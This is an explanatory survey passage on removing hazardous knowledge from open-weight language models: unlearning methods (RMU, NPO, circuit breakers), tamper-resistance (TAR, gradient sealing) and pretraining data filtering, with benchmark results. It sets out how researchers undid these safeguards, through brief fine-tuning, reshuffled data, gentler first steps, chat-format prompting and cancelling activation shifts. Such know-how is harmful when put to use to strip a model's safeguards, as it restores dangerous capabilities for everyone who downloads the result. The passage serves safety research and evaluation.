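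Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers train a model on biographies of 200 invented authors and then try to remove what it learned about some of them. Earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth of the authors without ruining the model. NPO was the first to give reasonable results when removing half of them.

Circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), changes a model's activations, as RMU does. RMU pushes them towards one random target, whereas circuit breaking only pushes them away from their original values. On the forget set, it reduces the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, which measures how closely their directions match. On the retain set, it keeps the old and new activations close together. The paper contrasts this with monitoring, which uses a detector to stop the model when harmful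 activations appear. Someone who downloads the model can easily delete a detector, whereas circuit breaking is at least part of the weights.

### The recovery studies of 2024

By the summer of 2024 there were signs that RMU's effect did not go deep. Arditi and Chughtai made the case in a post titled *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. That September, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that its inventors had published. For comparison they made two more versions themselves, one with NPO and one with refusal training on the same hazardous topics. All scores are for WMDP-Bio, on which the intact model scored 64.4:

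| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Cancelling the shift in activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised string before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

In the row for ten retain-set examples, fine-tuning restored about 92 per cent of what RMU had taken away, compared with 80 per cent for refusal training and 66 per cent for NPO. The examples came from harmless biology, and ten of them could not have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions about dangerous pathogens, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. On this measure, RMU, a specialised removal method, was easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. With 1,000 retain-set examples,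 all three versions recovered fully.

The last two attacks in the table don't change the weights. In one, the researchers measured how unlearning had shifted the activations and subtracted that shift while the model ran, which raised the RMU model slightly above its original score. The other adapted the kind of search that had failed against RMU in the original tests. That search had probably failed because RMU's noise misdirected it, and Li and colleagues had interpreted the failure as a sign of resilience.

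The recovered scores should be read cautiously, because restoring a quiz score is easier than restoring a useful assistant. Łucki and colleagues counted the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's choice. They found that some of the strings raised these scores without enabling the model to hold a conversation, and that others produced fluent answers that were often wrong. They also saw signs of deeper removal in NPO, which resisted most of the attacks better than the other methods did, but their NPO model had lost six points on MMLU before any attack.

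### Hidden facts and inferable columns

A sceptic could object that some of the recovered knowledge was new, and that the model had learned or guessed it during the attack. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule this out. They began with a strict definition of removal. Take a question with two equally plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct. In symbols,

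$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the researchers estimated it with an attack. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and used unlearning to try to remove them all from the model. Then they fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had removed the held-out facts, training on the others should not bring them back.

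Deeb and Roger applied this attack to Meta's Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. After the attack, each altered model had at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the intact model reached after the same fine-tuning. That figure slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the intact model scored 70 per cent on four-choice questions, an altered model at 88 per cent of that would score about 62, and the attack would have restored roughly four fifths of the margin above chance. The facts they had tried to remove remained recoverable even when they strengthened RMU until it wrecked the model's other knowledge.

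Deleting a column from a data file likewise hides the information without removing it if other columns reveal it. Suppose a clinic deletes patients' sex from a file but keeps their prescriptions. An intruder who knows the sex of twenty patients notices that, among them, only the women take contraceptive pills and only the men take a certain prostate drug. The intruder can then use the prescriptions to fill in the missing column for many of the other patients. In Deeb and Roger's test, the facts used for fine-tuning correspond to the twenty known patients, and the weights correspond to the prescriptions.

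However, inference from other columns is usually partial, as with the diagnoses that only hinted at where New York patients lived. Nearly everything could be recovered from the unlearned models. In that respect, they were more like a spreadsheet with a hidden column that anyone who knows the menu can display again.

The one exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught to the model by fine-tuning and then removed. With two of the three methods, accuracy after the attack stayed below 35 per cent, close to the 31 per cent reached by a model never trained on the birthdays. The third method, RMU, failed here too. Facts that a model has only just learned may be superficial and easy to erase, so experiments on them can make unlearning look better than it is. This also weakens the evidence for NPO from TOFU, which also used fine-tuning to teach the model about its invented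 authors.

A method that hid each fact in a separate way might pass the test without removing anything. The test also cannot assess a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into pieces that reveal nothing about each other. Still, the 2024 results were consistent enough that *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a 2025 review, concluded that existing techniques had a limited ability to remove hazardous knowledge thoroughly.

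### Forgotten images

Researchers can rarely compare an unlearned language model with one retrained without the forget set, because retraining costs too much. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), used image classifiers instead, which are small enough to retrain. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They made one classifier unlearn a tenth of the aeroplane pictures, choosing atypical ones that a model would struggle to recognise unless it had trained on them. For comparison, they trained a second classifier from scratch without those pictures.

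The second classifier recognised about half of the missing aeroplanes from what it had learned about other aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, lowered the first classifier's accuracy to about the same level, so by this measure they had succeeded. The researchers then fine-tuned both classifiers on only the retained pictures. The first classifier's accuracy on the missing aeroplanes rose to nearly 100 per cent, while the second's stayed at 50 per cent.

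Neither classifier was fine-tuned on the forgotten pictures, so the difference must come from something unlearning left in the weights. The methods that changed the weights least were the easiest to reverse. The effect disappeared with typical aeroplanes, because any classifier trained on thousands of ordinary aeroplanes will recognise another. Specialised hazardous knowledge is probably closer to the atypical pictures, since little else in the training data would supply it. But these are small classifiers forgetting particular images, a much narrower task than losing a capability.

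### Reflection's tests on facts

In November 2026, Proud and Fram published a broader test of whether existing methods can make an open-weight model safe to release. They looked for an edit that a developer could apply after finding a dangerous capability, that would survive an attack, and that would leave related skills intact. They tested public models with between 67 million and 8 billion weights, mostly Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. As harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, they used Perl, geography, invented facts about film directors, and fictional and encyclopedic topics such as Harry Potter. None of the methods met all three requirements, and they failed in four ways.

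Models can still recognise answers they no longer produce. Two versions of Qwen3-8B, trained to refuse questions about geography, refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers and asked the altered models whether each one was correct. When the suggestions included the correct answer, the altered models picked it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the intact model. This shows that the knowledge survived, but an attacker would have gained nothing by extracting it. Across all the questions, including those for which the small model never suggested the correct answer, the altered models were right 83.7 per cent of the time, while the small model's own most frequent answer was right 85.2 per cent of the time.

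RMU's results also differed by type of test. After the deepest edits, the correct answer ranked first in only 47 to 60 per cent of cases when the researchers compared possible completions of a sentence, but in every case when they used yes-or-no questions. All 24 RMU edits to geography also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

In a third experiment, on film directors, the researchers used a defence meant to mislead attackers about which internal direction produces refusals. Five of the twelve defended models passed the initial checks, and an attack stripped the refusals from all five. The attacked models named the right director in at most 46 per cent of cases, compared with 57 to 61 per cent for undefended models, but they still ranked the right director first of four at least 94 per cent of the time. The naming and ranking results are hard to compare because the two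 tests used different questions and the researchers chose among attacks partly by how well the models could still recognise the right director.

### The collapse of Perl

The second failure concerned skills. Proud and Fram used RMU on all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B to remove its ability to write Perl, and measured the result by running the programs it wrote. The intact model solved 94 per cent of the problems. Its success rate declined slowly at first and was still 45.5 per cent after 367 training steps, but six steps later it was 11.4 per cent. Such a sudden drop leaves a developer almost no room to stop at a chosen level. The usual warning signs were little help, since the probability the model gave to correct Perl code was a poor guide to whether its programs ran. This was a single run, but with a method that pushes activations towards random noise, performance fell even more abruptly, in one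 step, in all eight runs. With NPO, it declined more gradually over the range they measured.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. In five new runs of the all-layer edit, the researchers tried to stop as soon as the model's Perl skill had weakened enough, but its Bash skill broke down first in three of them. They then added Bash to the retain set and ran five more, and the Bash skill broke down first in all five.

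Editing a single layer worked better than the broad edits, which damaged neighbouring skills. Perl faded gradually, and in all five runs the researchers could afterwards pick a saved copy of the model that had lost about half its success rate in Perl while Python, Bash and general text stayed within the limits. But all five models regained at least half of the lost skill after fine-tuning on just eight examples. A model that had fallen from 94 to 47 per cent would have recovered to at least 70.

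### Changes that disappear in rounding

The third failure also affects gentle edits, because rounding can undo them. Developers usually train with 32 bits per weight and release the model in a 16-bit format called bf16, which rounds each weight to the nearest number it can store. Near 0.0123, those numbers are about 0.000061 apart. If a weight starts at one of them, rounding cancels any change smaller than half that gap, or about 0.00003.

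The closest number to 0.0123 that the format can store is 0.0123291. Here is what happens to a small and a larger change to that weight:

| | Small change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.0123291 | 0.0123291 |
| Change in training | +0.0000100 | +0.0001000 |
| Weight after training | 0.0123391 | 0.0124291 |
| Nearest storable numbers | 0.0123291 and 0.0123901 | 0.0123901 and 0.0124512 |
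| Weight in the saved file | 0.0123291 | 0.0124512 |

Rounding erases the small change, so the saved weight is the same as before. It keeps the larger change and makes it slightly bigger. The storable numbers are further apart for larger weights, so the format generally erases changes of less than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight's size.

A developer who tests a model before rounding its weights can therefore overestimate how much of the capability was removed. In early Perl runs with gradient ascent and a variant of NPO, Proud and Fram found that the drop in the model's probability for correct Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the versions still in training. They also cite earlier work in which rounding a model's weights to 4 bits restored unlearned information.

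Rounding can also undo an attack. An attack that used eight examples and the gentlest setting lost an estimated 82 per cent of its gains when the researchers ran the model at 16 bits, although that estimate is very uncertain. Rounding is not a defence, because somewhat stronger attacks kept nearly all of their gains. The number of erased changes also does not reliably predict behaviour. In another test, rounding erased around 40 per cent of the changes that had removed a model's refusals, but the model complied with almost exactly as many harmful requests as before rounding. In most of these comparisons, the lower precision also affected the arithmetic used to run the model, so rounding the stored weights may not explain the whole difference.

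### Looking for the right place to edit

An agency that removes sex from a dataset and then finds that prescriptions reveal it can coarsen or delete the prescriptions too. To do the same with a model, a developer would have to know which weights reveal the knowledge. Proud and Fram tried four methods that search for where a model stores a concept and then edit only there. None clearly did better than editing without the search.

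| What the method edited | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Components that a decomposition of the weights had linked to a fact | 67 million weights | No setting worked, even on the facts used to design the edit |
| Components linked to film directors in ten layers | Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy fell from 90 to between 66 and 70 per cent before neighbouring facts suffered |
| Internal features linked to Harry Potter or Ireland | Gemma-2-2b | Resisted recovery better than RMU, but so did some edits to random features |
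| The entries for particular names in the model's vocabulary | 67 million weights | Recall fell to 6 per cent, and rose to about 80 when entries from another model replaced them |

Some of these results are inconclusive rather than negative. In the film experiment, untargeted RMU removed about 70 percentage points, far more than the targeted edit, but nobody checked how much damage it had done by then. The researchers did not attack the targeted edit because their attack had been too weak to reverse RMU on the same facts, so its failure would have proved nothing. The Harry Potter result could mean that the method found the right features, or just that this kind of edit makes any model harder to retrain. In the vocabulary experiment, the replacement entries contained facts of their own, so the recovery doesn't show how much knowledge the rest of the model had kept. That method also needs each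 name to have its own entry, but only one of the 307 names checked in Qwen3 had one.

Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their evidence is limited because it comes from harmless stand-ins in fairly small models, some of the experiments were exploratory, and where an attack failed, a stronger one might have succeeded. The first two limitations could in principle mean that unlearning works better than the results suggest, since a rare fact about a pathogen may be easier to isolate than knowledge of Perl, but the third could only mean that it works less well. However, the 2024 studies used actual questions about hazardous biology and reached a similar conclusion.

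They also say that removal is not yet critical because open-weight models are not capable enough, which leaves time to find something better. That is debatable for cyber skills, given what GLM-5.3 can already do. They attribute much of the difficulty of finding where to edit to the original training, which scatters related concepts over the same weights.

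## Making the removal resist fine-tuning

RMU's loss measures how a model behaves right after editing and doesn't account for later fine-tuning, which may be why fine-tuning on a few examples was enough to undo the removal. A developer who expects attackers to fine-tune a model can try to train it to be tamper-resistant, which means that undoing the removal takes a lot of effort.

### Self-destructing models

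*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a model so that it is hard to adapt to a harmful task but still performs well on desirable ones. Anyone who fine-tuned it for the harmful task would end up with a poor model. The proposal came before most of the unlearning methods described above. At the time, the main ways to prevent misuse of powerful models were access restrictions and export controls, neither of which helps once the weights are public.

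The algorithm for making self-destructing models borrows from meta-learning, which usually looks for starting weights that a little fine-tuning can turn into a good model for a new task. This algorithm instead looks for starting weights from which fine-tuning makes little progress on the harmful task. The experiments used BERT-style models, an older kind that fills in missing words and doesn't write long answers.

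### The two loops of TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models. Its method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with ordinary unlearning. Like RMU, this step pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random noise, but it gives each token its own random target. TAR then trains the model in two nested loops.

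The inner loop plays the attacker. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps. At several points along the way, it calculates which change to the weights would have left the copy less able to predict such text. The outer loop plays the developer. It applies those corrections to the original weights, together with a correction that protects retained skills, and discards the copy. TAR repeats this 750 times. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

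$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);D_f)\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_r)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A_train | the attacks that the developer simulates |
| a(θ) | the weights after one of those attacks |
| D_f and D_r | the forget set and the retain set |
| L_TR | how confidently the attacked model predicts hazardous text |
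| L_retain | how much worse the model has become at ordinary text |
| λ_TR and λ_retain | how much weight to give each aim |

The first term depends on the weights after an attack, whereas RMU's loss depends only on the weights before one. The second term is the model's usual prediction error on harmless text plus a penalty, similar to RMU's, for changes in its activations.

An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the starting weights affects every step of the attack, which takes too much computation for a large model. TAR instead applies the correction computed on the attacked copy directly to the starting weights, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to them. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and the simulated attack moves it to 1.60. The slope of L_TR at 1.60 is 0.5, and the slope of L_retain at 1.00 is −0.8. With λ_TR at 4, λ_retain at 1 and a step size of 0.1,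 the new starting weight is 1.00 − 0.1 × (4 × 0.5 − 0.8) = 0.88. With the L_retain term alone, the weight would have risen to 1.08.

The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error very large for the first few steps of an attack, but the error stayed low after that. TAR instead maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, entropy is about 1.39 nats if each has a 25 per cent probability, and about 0.17 if one has 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. With this loss, the attacker's error eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

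### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The abstract of the 2024 version says that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and the paper reports 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The current version, revised and published in 2025, says only "hundreds of steps" and reports up to 26 attacks, which use 500 steps by default.

The revised paper gives these scores for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores after attack are averages over all the attacks, and guessing would score 25 on every test. The general knowledge test is MMLU without the subjects closest to the target.

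| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, intact | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, intact | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

This is a large improvement over RMU on average, but some attacks still succeeded. In biology, six of the 26 attacks brought the score above 50, and the best reached 68, close to the intact model's score. Under Proud and Fram's definition, which counts only the worst case, TAR failed for biology on its developers' own figures. It did better in the other two subjects, where the best attacks reached 38 and 36.

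TAR's resistance also depends on which attacks the developer simulated. An early version failed when attackers fine-tuned first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. After the researchers added a short form of this attack to the inner loop, the average score after longer versions of the attack fell from 58.7 to 29.7. Tamirisa and colleagues took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one by one. But developers can't patch weaknesses that nobody has found, or copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

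When TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model loses its general knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving the model's usefulness is the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge that it could also affect honest users. Fine-tuning a TAR model on economics raised its score in that subject from 59.7 to 64.7, but a user whose data included some of the hazardous material could end up with a ruined model. A vaccine researcher would be more likely than an economist to have such data.

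### The re-evaluation of December 2024

Qi, Wei, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how far TAR's results depended on the details of the attacks. They considered only attackers who fine-tune the model, the kind TAR was supposed to resist, and began by repeating three of the original attacks with the training data in different random orders. In the original paper, two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought the WMDP-Bio score to about 45. When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60, so an attacker could have succeeded just by trying again.

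They also found out why some attacks had failed. The first steps of fine-tuning produced enormous gradients, which determine how far each weight moves, and the resulting changes probably broke the model before it could relearn anything. Tamirisa and colleagues had found a similar fault in the earlier loss. When Qi and colleagues made the first steps smaller, fine-tuning ran smoothly and recovered most of the score much more reliably. Training on the retain set also worked, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights, as with RMU.

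Some of the knowledge that TAR was meant to remove was accessible without any fine-tuning. The first public TAR model scored about 25 on WMDP-Bio in the standard question format. When the researchers put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and read the answers from the model's full replies, the score rose above 45.

Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, another defence that pushes activations for harmful requests towards noise. Its developers had reported that it withstood fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their software always used the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them. At two of the learning rates, the most successful of five attacks then made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one after the same attack.

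Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this criticism in the 2025 version. They found that their retain set contained a lot of hazardous biology, so TAR had been training the model to keep some of what it was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and retrained the model, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that changing the question format no longer raised its score. Tamirisa and colleagues also traced the problem with random orders to software that had overridden their settings, so their test attacks used only orders already used in training. After correcting this, they too found that results varied at 1,000 steps, but they report that nearly all the resistance they describe held for 500 steps.

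Both groups therefore agree that TAR is unreliable at 1,000 steps. The re-evaluation's attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so it did not directly test the revised claim about 500. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say that outside testers have not confirmed resistance beyond several hundred steps for any method. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps.

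### TamperBench

One reason for such disagreements is that researchers tested each defence differently. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, including one with TAR. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, but two used only harmless ones and another altered the model's internal activations while it ran. An automated search tried 40 settings for each attack on each model.

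The researchers scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a model that started at 50 could fall to 45. Without this limit, an attack might look successful even if it had badly damaged the model. One unconstrained attack on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18.

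Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The TAR version's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary Llama model's, the clearest gain among the hardened versions. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. A less capable model may give less convincing answers, which could account for some of the gain.

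TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. It shows that an attacker can make a model comply, but not whether the model can answer correctly, and a confident wrong answer might score well. Hossain and colleagues say they did not focus on methods meant to leave a model without dangerous knowledge. Their results are strong evidence against relying on hardened refusals in an open-weight model, but only indirect evidence about capability removal.

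They also found that some defences work against weaker attacks. They limited one attack to 64 steps, made only 2 per cent of its training data harmful, and adjusted the defences to resist it. One defence, Booster, then reduced the harmfulness score of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack scored at least 0.82 against every version they tried. A defence like this may be useful against accidental damage, or against someone who hides a few harmful examples in a fine-tuning job on a company's own servers, but people who download the weights can choose their own training data and number of steps.

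In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported that simple methods can also weaken defences of this kind.

### Sealing the gradients

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method intended to block the changes that fine-tuning would make. The researchers, a different group from the one behind WMDP, point out that a model that gives no hazardous answers may still learn them quickly. But fine-tuning barely changes a weight whose gradient is close to zero.

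Many language models contain components called gates, which can help make the removal resist fine-tuning. A gate computes a number, u, from its input and passes it through a curve that is almost flat when u is very negative. The gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to the curve's slope. In the models that Li, Wang and colleagues used, the size of the slope is 0.5 when u is 0, about 0.05 when u is −4, and about 0.001 when u is −9. Pushing u far below zero should therefore slow any learning that relies on that gate.

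To choose the gates, the researchers briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and note which gates become more active. They then discard the copy, return to the original weights and add a penalty to an ordinary unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,u-\tau)^2\big]$$

The average is over the selected gates and the forbidden text, and τ is a negative threshold. With τ at −4, a gate at −1 adds 3² = 9 to the penalty, while a gate at −5 adds nothing. The rest of the loss suppresses forbidden answers and preserves normal behaviour. This method is simpler than TAR, which has to simulate a new attack for each of its 750 updates.

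On Zephyr-7B, the sealed model scored 34.1 on WMDP-Bio and 30.2 on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after 125 steps of an attack, compared with 65.4 and 43.8 for an undefended model. But ordinary RMU scored 34.8 on the biology questions in the same test, and did slightly better than sealing on two other summary measures of the attack. Łucki and colleagues had brought an RMU version of the same model back to 61.6 with ten examples. The two RMU models were not identical, but their different results suggest that this attack, which ran for only 150 steps, was too weak to show whether a defence is durable.

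The researchers also tested whether sealing could stop models from learning new facts about the invented authors in TOFU. Sealing usually beat the other defences, though often narrowly. On the largest Qwen model, with 9 billion weights, it made no useful difference when the attacker's examples differed from the developer's. After five rounds of training, the attacker could extract 92.9 per cent of the forbidden material by the study's measure, compared with 90.9 per cent from the undefended model. When both sides used the same examples, the figure for the sealed model was 45.1 per cent, but a developer can't expect to know an attacker's data in advance.

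The seal also loosens during an attack. In a smaller Qwen model, sealing reduced the average slope at the selected gates from 0.400 to 0.308, and ten rounds of the attack raised it back to 0.374. Even before the attack, the selected gates were below the threshold only about 3 per cent of the time. These measurements come from single runs, so the exact figures may not hold up, but they suggest that sealing somewhat slows the learning of forbidden material without preventing it.

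### The cost in ability and fluency

TAR's developers reported an average loss of 10.6 percentage points in general knowledge, which would already be a high price for a commercial model. They measured it with multiple-choice questions, for which a model only has to rank four letters. Qi and colleagues gave the corrected TAR model a wider range of tests, and the losses were much larger on those that require it to write:

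| Test | Intact model | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |

The model often wrote nonsense, even in reply to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", which makes it of little use to the vaccine researcher. Correcting the retain set had made this worse. To measure fluency, Qi and colleagues calculated how unpredictable the answers to 100 such questions were to GPT-2, an older model. Higher scores usually mean less fluent text. The intact model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the corrected one 16.4.

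The training that made the removal harder to undo may also have weakened the model's refusals. In one general test, the corrected TAR model complied with 18.8 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 4.3 per cent for the intact model.

Hossain and colleagues found similar losses of performance with two other defences, which reduced Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10. Attacks still made those models harmful. Gradient sealing seems to harm a model's usefulness much less, since Li, Wang and colleagues compared only models that had kept at least 95 per cent of their normal performance, and sealed models could still learn economics almost as well as undefended ones. But researchers have tested its resistance much less severely than TAR's.

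### Raising the price of recovery

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it "sufficiently onerous". Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 safe should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not indefinitely. Data protection often works to a similar standard. For example, HIPAA's Expert Determination method allows a very small risk of re-identification.

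Coarsening a data file deletes information from it. Once a clinic has replaced exact ages with ten-year bands, an intruder can't recover the ages without information from elsewhere. A model hardened against fine-tuning, however, may still contain the hazardous knowledge, in which case it is protected only by how hard that knowledge is to extract.

Attackers also have to pay for each person they re-identify. The agent that identified Hacker News users cost a few dollars per person, so identifying a million people that way would cost millions. A model's capability has to be restored only once, because whoever restores it can publish the new weights for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues note that people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Recovery therefore has to be expensive enough to deter the most capable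 person willing to share the result, not just the average attacker.

By that standard, even the resistance that TAR's developers first claimed might not be enough. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but they consider it unclear how big.

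## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering means leaving hazardous documents out of the training data. The closest equivalent in de-identification is a clinic leaving religion off its admission form, so that nobody can recover the answers, instead of deleting that column before sharing its file. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the reason for preferring filtering to later repairs: nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, so developers mostly filter the data for that stage.

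Hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate than personal details on an admission form. The form has separate questions, whereas a model trains on hundreds of millions of web pages, and the developer has to guess which ones teach the hazardous knowledge. Mistakes also take longer to correct. If the clinic realises late that a column was sensitive, it can issue a new file the same day, but a developer who missed a topic has to train a new model.

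### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter starts with a list of keywords. The researchers had a language model pick out scientific terms that seldom occur in general text from 15,231 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. They had it check that each term was relevant to biological risk, which left 6,178 terms. A simple program searched every document for them. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.

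The remaining documents went to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled examples to distinguish hazardous papers from general biology and everything else. It scored long documents in pieces, and the researchers discarded a document if any piece scored above a threshold. Searching for keywords takes almost no computing, and the whole pipeline, including building the classifier, used only 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the main model.

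The researchers also tried a stronger filter, which skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a test set where about a third of the documents were hazardous, the list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share of flagged documents must be higher on the open web, where hazardous papers are much rarer. A published sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "inactivated vaccine", so the filter would have removed a good deal of what a vaccine researcher might want the model to know.

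The table compares the unfiltered model with two filtered ones. Guessing would score 25 on each of the first three tests.

| Test | Unfiltered | Keyword list only | List and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all four answers shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 25.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.4 |

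When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. When the models could see all four answers, they still scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because they could rule out implausible ones. O'Brien and colleagues report no observed loss of unrelated capabilities. The keyword filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but MMLU includes some biology, and the average of the general tests fell by only half a point. However, these models are weak by current standards, and a stronger one would have more specialised knowledge to lose.

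### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

To test whether the knowledge would come back, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio forget set, which contains the kind of paper the filter was designed to exclude. Two passes through the set took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In two of the four runs they adjusted all the weights, and in the other two they trained a small set of additional weights, which takes less compute.

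They report that the filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the same result less favourably in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, writing that it took up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance. Either way, the effect lasted far longer than RMU's, which ten examples had mostly undone.

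In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, the method they used for comparison, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is good evidence that filtering left little hidden knowledge to recover. The evidence would be stronger if the text had been harmless biology, which Łucki and colleagues used to reverse RMU.

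O'Brien and colleagues tried to go beyond filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added these versions to the last part of training. This often raised the models' scores on WMDP-Bio. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

They do not present filtering as sufficient. The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt, and the fine-tuning attack took few resources.

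### Filtering at the AI companies

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested the method at Anthropic on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting hazardous documents. Giving a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written instructions on what to flag was the most accurate, but running it over all the training data would have cost too much. They instead used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier, which was almost as accurate on their test documents.

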